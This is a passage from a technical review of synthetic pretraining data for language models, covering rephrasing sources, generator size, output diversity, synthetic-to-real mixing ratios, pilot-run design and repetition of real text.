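The best text to rephrase may not be the best text to mix in. Niklaus and colleagues kept the format fixed as tutorials and varied both the source text and the text mixed in. Tutorials made from educational pages scored 14.32 when mixed with DCLM, 14.30 with educational pages, 13.61 with pages rated low for educational value, and 12.99 with Cosmopedia, a synthetic textbook corpus.

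Low-rated pages were useful sources for the generator, even though a student trained on them alone scored only 8.83. A student trained on educational pages alone scored 11.82, while one trained on an equal mix of educational pages and tutorials rephrased from low-rated pages scored 12.99. Rephrasing the low-rated pages as FAQs instead raised the score to 14.39, almost the same as with FAQs made from good pages.

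*BeyondWeb* reports similar results with a different generator and source corpus. Training on good real text mixed with rephrased low-quality pages gave 48.6 percent average accuracy, compared with 49.2 percent when the rephrased pages were good and 45.6 percent when the low-quality pages were not rephrased. The method also works outside English. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues, 2024) reports higher test scores from rephrased English, German, Italian and Spanish web pages, in both monolingual and multilingual training.

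Developers who already have a strong web corpus may gain little from adding synthetic text made from it. When Niklaus and colleagues generated tutorials from DCLM and mixed them with DCLM, the student scored 13.69, marginally below the 13.77 of DCLM alone. Mixing the same tutorials with educational pages gave 14.77. That higher score may come partly from combining two corpora with different strengths, one better on everyday knowledge and the other on school science. The study reports no student trained on half DCLM and half educational pages without synthetic text, which would show how much of the gain depends on the generated text.

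### How large the generator needs to be

A larger generator contains more knowledge and follows instructions better, but it needs more compute per token. The table shows results from Niklaus and colleagues, who used five sizes of Gemma 3 to write word problems for the same kind of student model. The last column is a plain average of the eleven tests other than SQuAD.

| Generator size | Reported average | SQuAD | GSM8K | Average without SQuAD |
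|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 | 10.40 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 | 11.08 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 | 11.39 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 | 11.16 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 | 11.34 |

The paper concludes that a generator with more than a billion parameters brings no additional benefit for most prompts. The 1-billion-parameter generator has the best reported average of the five, but its lead comes entirely from SQuAD. Without that test, all three larger generators are slightly ahead. The differences are small for models that take many times the computation to run, so the case for using the 1-billion-parameter generator is stronger than the case for ranking it first.

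Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. They had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers. They then trained about 200 models with a billion parameters each on 5 billion tokens, of which 0.5 to 20 percent were synthetic. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator consistently led to a lower validation loss than text from the 3-billion-parameter one. Text from the 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter one for questions and answers, and consistently worse for clear prose.

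In *BeyondWeb*, text from Llama 3 generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters raised student models' average accuracy from 45.5 percent to 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 percent, respectively. Most of the improvement came by 3 billion parameters. The studies used different prompts, source pages and measures, so there is no reason to expect them to share a threshold for generator size. Across the studies, very small generators do worse, and the returns from larger ones diminish well before 70 billion parameters.

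General test scores seem to be a poor guide to choosing a generator for rephrasing, possibly because the page supplies the facts and the generator needs only to understand it and write clearly. *BeyondWeb* compared four generators with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest test score, 59.6 percent, but the student trained on its text scored highest, at 49.9. Phi-4 had the highest test score, 66.6 percent, and the student trained on its text scored 49.5. With one student per generator, differences this small don't establish a ranking, but they give no sign that the strongest model rephrases best.

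Niklaus and colleagues estimate that REWIRE, a corpus of guided rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, took about 352,000 GPU hours to generate 400 billion tokens. Their own corpus, FinePhrase, took only about 14,700 GPU hours to generate 486 billion tokens with SmolLM2. Student models trained on FinePhrase's tables mixed with educational pages averaged 17.18, compared with 13.49 for those trained on REWIRE alone, though the two setups differ in more than the generator.

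### Where a stronger generator may still help

The benefit of a larger generator is clearest in arithmetic. In the Gemma experiment, the GSM8K score rose with every increase in generator size, from 10.60 to 14.30. Each score comes from a single student model, and GSM8K is a noisy test, but noise alone is unlikely to put five scores in the expected order. An average over twelve tests can conceal this gain, so the GSM8K score is a better guide for a developer who wants word problems mainly to teach calculation.

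More demanding instructions also seem to need larger generators. The guided-rewrite prompt tells the generator to act as an expert, think through the purpose of a draft and then write an improved version. With this prompt, the average rose from 13.72 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to 14.58 for the 4-billion one, then fell to 14.24 at 27 billion. The REWIRE paper argued that salvaging poor web pages takes a large model. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by comparing Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on four prompts. With poor source pages, the larger model did better only for tutorials (13.43 against 12.99), and it did worse by more than a point for FAQs.

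Larger students might benefit more from a larger generator. A student with 500 million parameters scored 0.65 points higher with word problems from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma than with those from the 12-billion one. Students with 2.9 and 6.2 billion parameters did better with the 12-billion-parameter generator, by 0.43 and 0.21 points respectively. But the 2.9-billion-parameter student scored 1.65 points lower with the 4-billion-parameter generator than with the 12-billion one, for no obvious reason, so single runs are evidently too erratic to support a trend of a few tenths of a point.

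None of these size experiments covers textbook-style text, where the generator has to supply the facts. The generator's knowledge should matter more there, as *BeyondWeb* argues, but the paper doesn't test this by varying the size of a textbook generator. The paper also cautions that its threshold of 3 billion parameters may not hold for harder tests or more sophisticated methods of generation. A test average can also miss errors that users would notice, such as false details about obscure people, because few test questions are about such people.

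### Repetitive output

SmolLM2 was the best generator in the Hugging Face study, although it was far from the best at following instructions. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 word problems from SmolLM2 with 1,000 from Qwen 3, using versions with 1.7 billion parameters. All of Qwen's outputs had a problem and a solution, whereas only 68 percent of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. In a larger audit of 10,000 outputs per generator, 23 percent of SmolLM2's math outputs contained no digits, compared with 0.1 percent of Qwen's. SmolLM2 also got only 57 percent of its equations right, compared with 79 percent for Qwen.

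The paper's explanation is "template collapse", meaning Qwen's output was so uniform that students soon had little left to learn from it. In the audit, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. Qwen's outputs had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems. The Qwen sample printed in the paper begins with the bold heading "Problem:", which takes up all of the first ten characters, including the two asterisks before it. An audit limited to those characters would treat two different problems under that heading as identical. The earlier check on 1,000 outputs is stronger evidence, because 115 of Qwen's began with the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening occurred only three times.

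Variety of openings doesn't explain the ranking of the other generators either. Falcon 3 had only 476 different openings but produced the second-best students, with an average of 15.54, while Gemma 3 had 1,857 and its students averaged 14.72. Across the outputs, the paper reports that more uniform formatting went with modestly worse student performance, with a rank correlation of −0.29 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

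Another possible reason SmolLM2 did well is that its instruction training included similar rewriting tasks. Its advantage was also concentrated on SQuAD, where models trained on its text averaged 59.7, compared with 46.2 to 51.6 for the other families. The evidence suggests that perfect compliance with a template is a poor goal, but it doesn't justify choosing a generator that follows templates poorly just to get variety.

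Variety may matter more in longer training. At 21 billion tokens, Hugging Face found no significant gain from combining formats, generators or both. Students trained on a mixture scored about the average of those trained on its ingredients separately. *BeyondWeb* trained one-billion-parameter students on a trillion tokens, 40 percent of them synthetic. The benefit of text in a single style levelled off, while the benefit of DatologyAI's mixture of styles kept growing. However, DatologyAI sells data curation and has not released the corpus. In the comparison with Cosmopedia, the run also had to go through Cosmopedia's roughly 27 billion tokens about 15 times to reach the 400 billion it needed.

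### What to check before mixing

Comparing a few hundred outputs with their source pages is an easy first check of whether the generator followed the instruction and whether it added facts. Some problems come from the prompt itself. For example, one prompt for Wikipedia-style prose has the generator begin every answer with "Here is a paraphrased version:". Unless the developer removes that line, it will appear millions of times in the student's training data.

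Simple programs can check the rest of the corpus. They can count word problems without digits, recompute the equations, and look for names and numbers that don't occur in the source. Repetition checks work better if they strip standard headings first and compare stretches of text longer than ten characters. Programs can also check the distribution of lengths. SmolLM2's outputs ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens, and a four-token document can't contain a problem and its solution.

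Developers also need to search for test questions in the synthetic text and in the real text beside it. Niklaus and colleagues' rephrased text had 735 documents per billion tokens that overlapped with test questions, somewhat fewer than its source and far fewer than REWIRE, which had about 1,900. But DCLM, their main baseline, had only 365, so the half-and-half mixtures contained about twice as many overlapping documents as the corpus they were meant to beat.

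The overlaps probably didn't cause the reported gains. HellaSwag accounts for about 30 percent of the matches in the educational pages and in the text made from them, compared with 8 percent in DCLM, yet the mixtures scored lower than DCLM on that test. To catch reworded questions as well, a developer can sample test questions, retrieve the synthetic documents closest in meaning and read them.

Hugging Face compared two automatic quality scores designed for web pages with the performance of students across its 90 experiments, and neither score was a reliable predictor. The educational score of the synthetic text had almost no relationship with performance (a rank correlation of −0.08). It tended to be lower for tables, FAQs and mathematical notation, the formats that helped most. The score from DCLM's filter had a correlation of 0.56, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.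 Hugging Face concluded that developers have to train students on the text and test them. For a comparison of formats, this means using the same real text, budget and student each time, and reporting every test separately.

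## How much synthetic text to mix in

Niklaus and colleagues used half synthetic text in most of their runs, and Ulm and colleagues used 30 percent. Both teams also varied the share while keeping the total training budget fixed, as did Kang and colleagues at Meta. The best share in these experiments ranged from under 5 percent to 80 percent, depending on the text and the measure.

### A loss curve for each mixture

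In Meta's study, the largest, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models. They used about 600 for their main comparison, 400 more for a finer search over the share of synthetic text, and most of the rest to test different generators.

The main comparison has ten training corpora. One is entirely unfiltered web text, and in the other nine, Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites or textbook chapters replace 33, 67 or 100 percent of that text. The models have between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 200 billion tokens. Each was trained for a single pass over its text, so repetition does not affect the results.

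For models with 1 billion parameters, the team fitted a curve to the validation loss of each mixture:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L$ is the validation loss. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited tokens of this mixture, because the model is finite and text is not fully predictable. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the part of the loss that more tokens can remove. $B$ sets its size, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks as $D$ grows.

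The same team estimates these constants in a later paper, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), and puts $\beta$ at 0.321 for unfiltered web text. At that value, doubling the tokens removes 20 percent of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes almost nine times as many tokens.

To check the curves, Kang and colleagues fitted them to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion. The predictions were off by 0.41 percent on average. The rephrased corpora had only 100 billion tokens each, so the check covered the mixtures with 33 percent rephrased text but not those with 67 percent. The team then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 80 times the largest token count used to fit them.

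### Meta's best shares by type of text

Models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster at large budgets than models trained on web text alone. A modest difference in loss can produce such a ratio because the loss curve flattens as training goes on. If both curves level off at the same loss and $\beta$ is 0.321, a fivefold speed-up means the mixture's loss above that level is 40 percent lower at the same budget, and a tenfold speed-up means it is 52 percent lower. The speed-up is measured in training tokens, so it excludes the computation needed to generate the synthetic text, and it would be smaller against filtered web text.

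Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, so the gain came from mixing the two. Raising the share of rephrased text from 33 to 67 percent made little difference at 1 billion parameters, but the share of textbook-style text mattered a lot. Models trained with 33 percent textbook-style text overtook those trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens. Models trained with 67 percent stayed behind, and those trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse still.

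The finer search used models with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens. The best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30 percent at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 percent in the smallest runs towards 30 percent in the larger ones. For textbook text, it was under 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below that of rephrased text.

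It is safer to conclude that the best share of rephrased text lies between 20 and 50 percent than to put it at 30 percent. The team's search covered shares of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 percent, with nothing between 20 and 50, so the 30 percent figure must come from some kind of interpolation. The nearest share that the team trained on directly was 33 percent, in the main comparison.

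Kang and colleagues also varied the model size at a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens. As models grew, 67 percent rephrased text became slightly worse than 33 percent, and the advantage of 33 percent textbook text over web text seemed to shrink. They conclude that high synthetic shares work less well when model size increases than when the token budget does. However, their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and their projections extend to 400 billion.

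All of these results concern loss. The study ran no tests of grammar, knowledge or reasoning, which its authors list as a limitation.

### Grammar and state tracking from 10 to 90 percent

The sweep in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* includes such tests. It mixes the original corpus with text generated by contrastive decoding, using the bad model that worked best (the checkpoint from step 500), and trains ten students at each share of synthetic text. The last column gives the average relative gain over the baseline on all seven tests, including the two reading measures not listed here.

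| Synthetic share | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLiMP | BLiMP Supplement | Entity Tracking | EWoK | WUG | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 24.46 | 71.03 | 64.10 | 27.82 | 53.18 | 66.90 | |
| 10% | 24.11 | 72.11 | 63.59 | 27.22 | 53.45 | 66.10 | −0.4% |
| 20% | 23.64 | **72.49** | 64.94 | 31.25 | 53.53 | 66.35 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 23.73 | 71.72 | **65.10** | 30.38 | **53.80** | **70.55** | **4.9%** |
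| 40% | **23.42** | 70.90 | 63.69 | **33.30** | 53.41 | 66.50 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 23.64 | 69.46 | 62.84 | 28.68 | 53.36 | 67.00 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 23.86 | 68.91 | 62.30 | 30.45 | 53.04 | 68.35 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 25.13 | 68.18 | 62.42 | 31.01 | 52.91 | 64.75 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 26.14 | 67.42 | 61.30 | 30.57 | 52.73 | 64.28 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 30.00 | 66.50 | 59.86 | 31.76 | 52.57 | 65.06 | 1.2% |

The shares include only the newly generated text. With TinyStories included, the total share of model-written text runs from about 46 percent in the second row to 94 percent in the last.

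Perplexity is nearly flat between 20 and 50 percent synthetic text, so 40 percent, where it is lowest, may not be the precise optimum. Above 60 percent, perplexity rises steeply. The BLiMP score peaks at 20 percent and then falls at every step, by six points in total. Standard errors are about 0.2 points, so this decline is the clearest trend in the table.

Students trained with 20 and 50 percent synthetic text have the same perplexity, 23.64, but their scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, differ by three points. At 50 percent, perplexity is better than the baseline but the BLiMP score is 1.6 points lower, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would miss the loss in grammar. BLiMP covers many constructions that are too rare in running text to affect perplexity much.

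At high shares, the synthetic text seems to have done some harm beyond reducing the amount of real text. At a share of 70 percent, the students made about five passes over the original corpus, as many as the generator had made at step 2,500. The generator at that step scored 71.22 on BLiMP and had a perplexity of 24.62. The students, which also saw about 1.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, did worse on both measures, with 68.18 and 25.13. The comparison is rough because the learning-rate schedules differ.

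Entity Tracking scores are slightly below the baseline at 10 percent synthetic text and above it at every share from 20 percent up, by three points on average. Within that range there is no trend. Students trained with 90 percent synthetic text score about the same as those with 20 percent, although their grammar scores are six points lower. If contrastive text taught students to follow objects through a passage, more of it would probably help more, at least up to a point. A quick jump followed by a plateau looks more like a behavior students learn from a small amount of synthetic text, such as copying less from the prompt. All nine mixtures also use the same synthetic corpus, so they are not independent evidence for contrastive text.

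Ulm and colleagues chose 30 percent synthetic text because it gave the best average, and they note that similar shares of back-translated text have worked in machine translation. The lead of 30 percent is fragile because much of it comes from WUG, where 30 percent did clearly better than 20 or 40 percent but the gain shrank on new corpora. On the five tests with right answers, the average gain is 3.1 percent with 20 percent synthetic text and 3.7 percent with either 30 or 40 percent.

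The synthetic corpus always has about 100 million tokens, so raising its share in the sweep also means more passes over it. At 90 percent, students go through the synthetic text about 18 times and the original text fewer than twice. At 40 percent, they make about eight passes over the synthetic text and ten over the original. This is close to the least repetition possible with these two corpora, which may be why perplexity is lowest at that share. A larger synthetic corpus could shift the best share upwards.

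### Benchmark averages at higher shares

Hugging Face's sweep found a much higher best share of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues varied the mix of educational web pages and text from SmolLM2 in steps of 10 percent, keeping the total fixed at 21 billion tokens. They averaged the 12-test score over their four new formats.

| Synthetic share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
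|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

The differences in score between mixes with 60 percent or more synthetic text are within the normal variation between runs. The paper reports that word problems and tables did best at 70 to 80 percent, and that FAQs and tutorials levelled off at 60 percent.

The paper compares these scores with DCLM's 13.8, but the educational pages alone, which scored 11.8, are a better baseline for measuring the effect of the synthetic share. Making 10 percent of the text synthetic adds 3.3 points, and raising the share to the plateau adds only another 1.7, so about 2 billion synthetic tokens provide two thirds of the benefit. This pattern would be surprising if the benefit came mainly from better explanations of facts, since nine tenths of the text is the same kind as before. Students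 may instead be learning to answer questions in the format of the tests, which should take relatively few examples. Scores for each test at each share would help to settle this, but the paper gives only the averages.

The averages may also hide losses on particular tasks. With Gemma as the generator, going from half real text to none lowered scores on everyday knowledge and reduced the average by about a point. In the SmolLM2 sweep, the average with 90 percent synthetic text is still higher than with 50 percent. Keeping even 10 percent real text may therefore prevent most of the drop, though this is uncertain because the two experiments used different generators.

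### Common and rare knowledge

None of these sweeps measures what happens to facts that appear only a few times in the real text. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, have a theory of this. They rank pieces of knowledge from the most common to the rarest and assume that the piece at rank $i$ appears in real data with probability proportional to $i^{-s}$, where $s$ is greater than 1. Synthetic data has the same proportions up to some rank $k$ and nothing beyond it, because generators seldom produce their least likely outputs. If $r$ is the real share of the training data, the model sees piece $i$ with probability

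$$q_i = r\,p_i + (1-r)\,p'_i,$$

where $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are its probabilities in real and synthetic data.

Learning then has three phases. At first, real and synthetic examples both help, because both are full of common knowledge. This phase ends after about $k^s$ examples, the number needed on average to encounter the piece at rank $k$, which has a probability of roughly $k^{-s}$. Progress then slows, because most new examples repeat what the model has already learned. Pieces just beyond rank $k$ occur only in the real part, with a probability of about $r k^{-s}$, so the model needs about $k^s/r$ examples to encounter them. After that, the error falls again, at a rate that depends only on the number of real examples.

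The plateau lengthens as the share of synthetic data grows. With 30 percent synthetic data, it ends 1.4 times as late as it begins, and with 90 percent, 10 times as late. According to this theory, a developer can replace a third of the real data with little harm to rare knowledge, but replacing nine tenths does substantial harm.

Wang and colleagues tested the three phases on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, using corrupted copies of the pictures as synthetic data. They made some classes more common than others, with $s = 2$, left the 30 rarest out of the synthetic part, and set the real share to 6.25 percent. The theory predicts changes of pace at 4,900 and 78,400 examples. Accuracy and loss on common and rare classes followed the expected pattern as the training set grew from 100 to a million examples. A simulation with other real shares showed the same three phases.

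This supports the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption that text from a language model has a cut-off, because the researchers built the cut-off into the data. The paper's language experiments test a method for scoring data, not the three phases. The assumption seems reasonable for continuations and textbooks, where the generator has to supply the content. It is doubtful for rephrasing, because a page about an obscure village gives the generator the rare facts. The theory also leaves out differences in style, which may be why it doesn't explain the poor results of textbook text in Meta's smallest runs, where it predicts that synthetic text is as useful as real text.

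### Why the best shares differ

The choice of measure probably explains most of the gap between Meta's 30 percent and Hugging Face's 60 to 80 percent. Validation loss on ordinary prose measures how well a student predicts such prose, and each synthetic token replaces a real one that resembles the test more closely. Hugging Face's tests consist of questions, as does much of its synthetic text. The measure also matters within a single experiment. In the contrastive-decoding sweep, the same students did best with 20 percent synthetic text on BLiMP and 40 percent on perplexity.

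The quality of the real text matters too, because adding synthetic text means giving up what the model would have learned from the real text it replaces. Tutorials raised Hugging Face's average when they replaced half of the educational pages but not when they replaced half of DCLM, so the best share of tutorials to mix with DCLM may be well below one half. But the quality of the real text can't explain why Hugging Face's best share is higher than Meta's, because weaker real text should favour a higher synthetic share, and Meta's unfiltered pages were weaker.

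Meta's results for textbook and rephrased text show how much the type of synthetic text matters, since both were obtained with the same real text, budgets and measure. Some types may not help at any share. In language-model experiments on Wikipedia articles, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that mixtures with 30, 60 and 90 percent synthetic text all gave a higher loss than real text alone.

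A larger training budget can raise or lower the best share of synthetic text. In Meta's single-pass runs, it raised the best share of textbook-style text and lowered that of questions and answers. When real text is limited, a longer run also repeats it more, so the alternative to adding synthetic text is reusing passages the model has already been trained on many times.

Studies disagree on whether larger models do better with more or less synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that they did better with less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite for runs of a trillion tokens, where the best share was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion. But the researchers tried only 0, 12.5 and 25 percent for the larger model, so its best share was the highest one tested. Their setting also differs from Meta's because they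 use synthetic text to supplement real text that is repeated during training. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) examines how much synthetic text models can take without much harm, rather than how much helps them most. It reports that models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3 percent of their baseline at shares of up to 20 percent, and that larger models tolerated about twice the share.

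### Choosing a share with pilot runs

Because so many factors affect the best share of synthetic text, a share taken from another paper is only a starting point. A developer can find a better one by training small student models on several mixtures.

1. Choose the measures before the first run. These should include the loss on each source of real text separately and a few tests of the abilities that the final model needs, among them at least one that the synthetic text does not resemble in format.
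2. Try shares of 0, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent, and add 2 and 5 percent for textbook-style text. Count the share in generated tokens. If the best result is at the end of the range, extend the range.
3. Keep the total number of tokens the same for every share, and match the repetition planned for the full run. If the full run would make five passes over its real text without any synthetic text, a pilot of 10 billion tokens should use only 2 billion tokens of real text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* sets the mixing fraction and the number of passes over the real text separately, which makes it easier to see which of them causes a change.
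4. Train at several budgets, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens, and fit a loss curve for each share. Each budget needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule. Leave the largest budget out of the fit at first and check whether the curve predicts it.
5. Repeat the baseline and the best two or three shares with at least three seeds.
6. If several shares tie, take the lowest. It costs less to generate and keeps more of the rare material in the real text.
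7. Before the full run, compare the chosen share with real text alone once more, at the largest scale the budget allows.

This experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Kang and colleagues could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 15 billion tokens a day, using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Testing six shares of synthetic text at each of the four budgets above would take 450 billion tokens in total, or 30 days on one such machine, before any repeats.

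The number of seeds determines which differences a pilot can detect. In Niklaus and colleagues' repeated runs with 500-million-parameter students, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.44 with real text alone and 0.20 when half the mixture was synthetic tables. If two mixtures each had a standard deviation of 0.20 and were run with three seeds, their scores would have to differ by about a third of a point for the gap to reach two standard errors. Several neighbouring shares in Hugging Face's sweep have scores that differ by less than that.

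### How small pilots can mislead

A share that wins in a small run may lose in a large one. Ardalani and colleagues fitted loss curves for 23 corpora, using more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found that the curves often cross. Their formula adds a term for the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The paper gives the formula's constants for mixtures of web text with questions and answers. We can use them to calculate the loss at two scales, the larger being that of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives the following losses.

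| Share of questions and answers | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 | 1.80 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 1.66 |
| 67% | 3.0 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 1.71 |

A 67 percent share has the lowest loss at the smaller scale, and a 33 percent share has the lowest at the larger one. The exact values are not very reliable, though. Kang and colleagues found the two shares about equally good at 1 billion parameters, so the formula probably exaggerates the gap in the first column. The estimates of $E$ are also unstable. In the earlier paper, every mixture of real and synthetic text had a lower $E$ than web text alone, but in the later one, $E$ is 1.42 for web text and 1.53 for the mixture with 67 percent questions and answers. Such curves are useful for extrapolating to a few times the size of the largest pilot, but not for choosing between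 mixtures at a thousand times its size.

A short pilot can also lead a developer to reject a mixture that would do better with more training. The mixture with 33 percent textbook text overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens, so a developer with a budget of 10 billion would have rejected it. If a mixture is still improving relative to the baseline at the pilot's largest budget, the pilot is too short to support a decision.

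Loss of rare knowledge is the hardest to detect. If Wang and colleagues' theory is right, real and synthetic text are almost equally useful until the student has learned the common material, so a high share of synthetic text will look safe in a short pilot. A direct check is to ask the students about facts that appear only a few times in the real text and see whether their answers get worse as the synthetic share rises. A small student may know too few of these facts for a useful comparison, and then only the larger run in the last step can reveal the damage.

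## When real text is scarce: synthetic text or more passes over the real text

A developer who has used up the available real text can train on it again or have a generator write new text from it. In the contrastive-decoding experiment, samples from a generator trained only on the same real text helped student models more than further passes over that text did, even though such a generator adds no new facts.

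### Why a model's own samples can help

Processing a data set cannot add to the information it holds about its source, a result known as the data processing inequality. This limits what a perfect learner could gain from synthetic text. An actual student learns only part of what its corpus implies, so it can gain from text that spells out the rest. For example, models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A", as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Suppose a corpus's only sentence about Ada Holm is "The Alder Bridge was Ada Holm's first design." A synthetic sentence that begins with Holm and ends with the bridge adds no information, but it trains the student to predict the bridge from Holm's name, which the original sentence does not.

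There are at least five possible reasons for a gain, and each needs a different control.

| Possible reason for the gain | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The student repeats the real text less, so it memorises less | Tune the baseline's number of passes and its protection against memorising, and see whether a gain remains |
| The generated text is better than the average real document | Repeat only the best real documents |
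| The generated text makes relations between documents explicit | Compare it with text from a generator that has not learned those relations |
| Training the generator adds computation | Spend the same computation on real text, for example on several models whose predictions are averaged |
| The generator brings in knowledge from outside the corpus (distillation) | Train the generator from scratch on the student's corpus |

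### How far repetition goes

Repeating real text is a strong baseline. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a corpus are almost as good as fresh text, and that returns diminish rapidly after about 40. Consistent with the first finding, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on 200 billion tokens twice did about as well as one trained on 400 billion different tokens.

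In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) repeated much smaller corpora, of 0.4 to 4 billion tokens. They ended each run when the loss on a separate reference set stopped improving, after 13 to 18 passes. A student with 400 million parameters, trained repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens, reached the accuracy it would have reached with a single pass over 6.6 billion tokens of fresh text.

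Choosing which documents to repeat added little. One variant repeated a shrinking set of the highest-quality documents, and another repeated the documents that seemed most useful to the student at that point in training. Across four combinations of model and corpus size, neither closed more than 12 percent of the gap between plain repetition and fresh text, and one result was slightly worse than plain repetition. If synthetic text helps much more than this, its advantage must come from more than resembling the best real documents.

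The number of useful passes also depends on the training settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. If a developer leaves it at a value meant for a single pass, the baseline trained on repeated real text overfits early, and the comparison overstates the benefit of synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a study from Stanford, therefore tunes the baseline's learning rate, weight decay and number of passes until no neighbouring setting gives a lower loss.

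### Many rephrasings of every page

The Stanford team trained student models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web pages from DCLM, about 200 million tokens. The tuned baseline reached a validation loss of 3.55 on held-out pages of the same kind. The team then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The loss fell with each increase in the number of rewrites and levelled off near 3.41, a 13 percent reduction in perplexity from the baseline. Because the held-out pages are ordinary web text, the improvement can't have come from rewrites that matched the style of the test.

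To express such a gain as an amount of real text, the study uses a curve for how loss falls with the amount of real text $D$:

$$L(D) = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89.$$

The ratio between the amounts of text that match the two losses is

$$\left(\frac{3.55-1.89}{3.41-1.89}\right)^{1/0.23} \approx 1.47,$$

or 1.48 with unrounded losses. The table compares this result with two other ways of using 32 generations per page. The last two losses are calculated from the curve, and the token counts from average lengths.

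| Training text | Loss | Equivalent real text | Generated tokens | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pages only | 3.55 | 200 million tokens | | |
| With shuffled rephrasings | 3.41 | 1.48 times as much | 3.7 billion | 5% |
| With stitched rephrasings | 3.37 | 1.64 times as much | 3.7 billion | 6% |
| With inserted rationales | 3.34 | 1.80 times as much | 2.2 billion | 9% |

In the second row, adding 3.7 billion generated tokens helps about as much as adding 96 million real ones, a ratio of about 39 to 1. A developer who could find that much more real text would do about as well by adding it instead.

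Stitched rephrasing joins all 32 rephrased versions of a page, followed by the original, into one long document called a "megadoc". Without stitching, the versions are scattered across the corpus. The student trains on 4,096 tokens at a time, so it usually gets five or six versions of the same page together. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. The researchers suspect that predicting a detailed page from vaguer versions teaches the student more than the reverse.

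To insert rationales, the program cuts each page into 33 pieces. At each cut, the generator takes the text on both sides as input and writes the background and reasoning that lead from one to the other. The program then inserts these passages at the cuts, again making one long document.

In this study, adding synthetic text made it worthwhile to repeat the real text more. With two shuffled rephrasings per page, the best setting was four passes over the stream of real pages. With 32 rephrasings, the best setting was 16 passes. Three quarters of the sequences then came from the synthetic stream, so about 71 percent of all training tokens were generated. The best megadoc runs made 32 passes and took nine tenths of their sequences from the synthetic stream. Both values were the highest the team tried, so longer training might have helped.

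With two stitched rephrasings per page, the loss was 3.456 with the real stream and 3.521 without it, so the real stream accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement over the baseline.

Longer training also explains why the advantage of megadocs grows with the number of generations. When the team trained megadoc students with the settings that were best for shuffled rephrasings, megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew. The best megadoc runs take about five times as many training steps as the best run with shuffled rephrasings. That is worthwhile only for a developer who has very little text and plenty of computation.

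### Does the gain come from the generator's own knowledge?

Llama 3.1 8B has about 27 times as many parameters as the students and trained on trillions of tokens, so distillation is an obvious explanation. It is especially plausible for the test scores, because of the three tests, SciQ, ARC Easy and PIQA, the first two consist of science questions. The prompt for rationales also includes a request for "any missing background knowledge", and rationales gave the largest gain.

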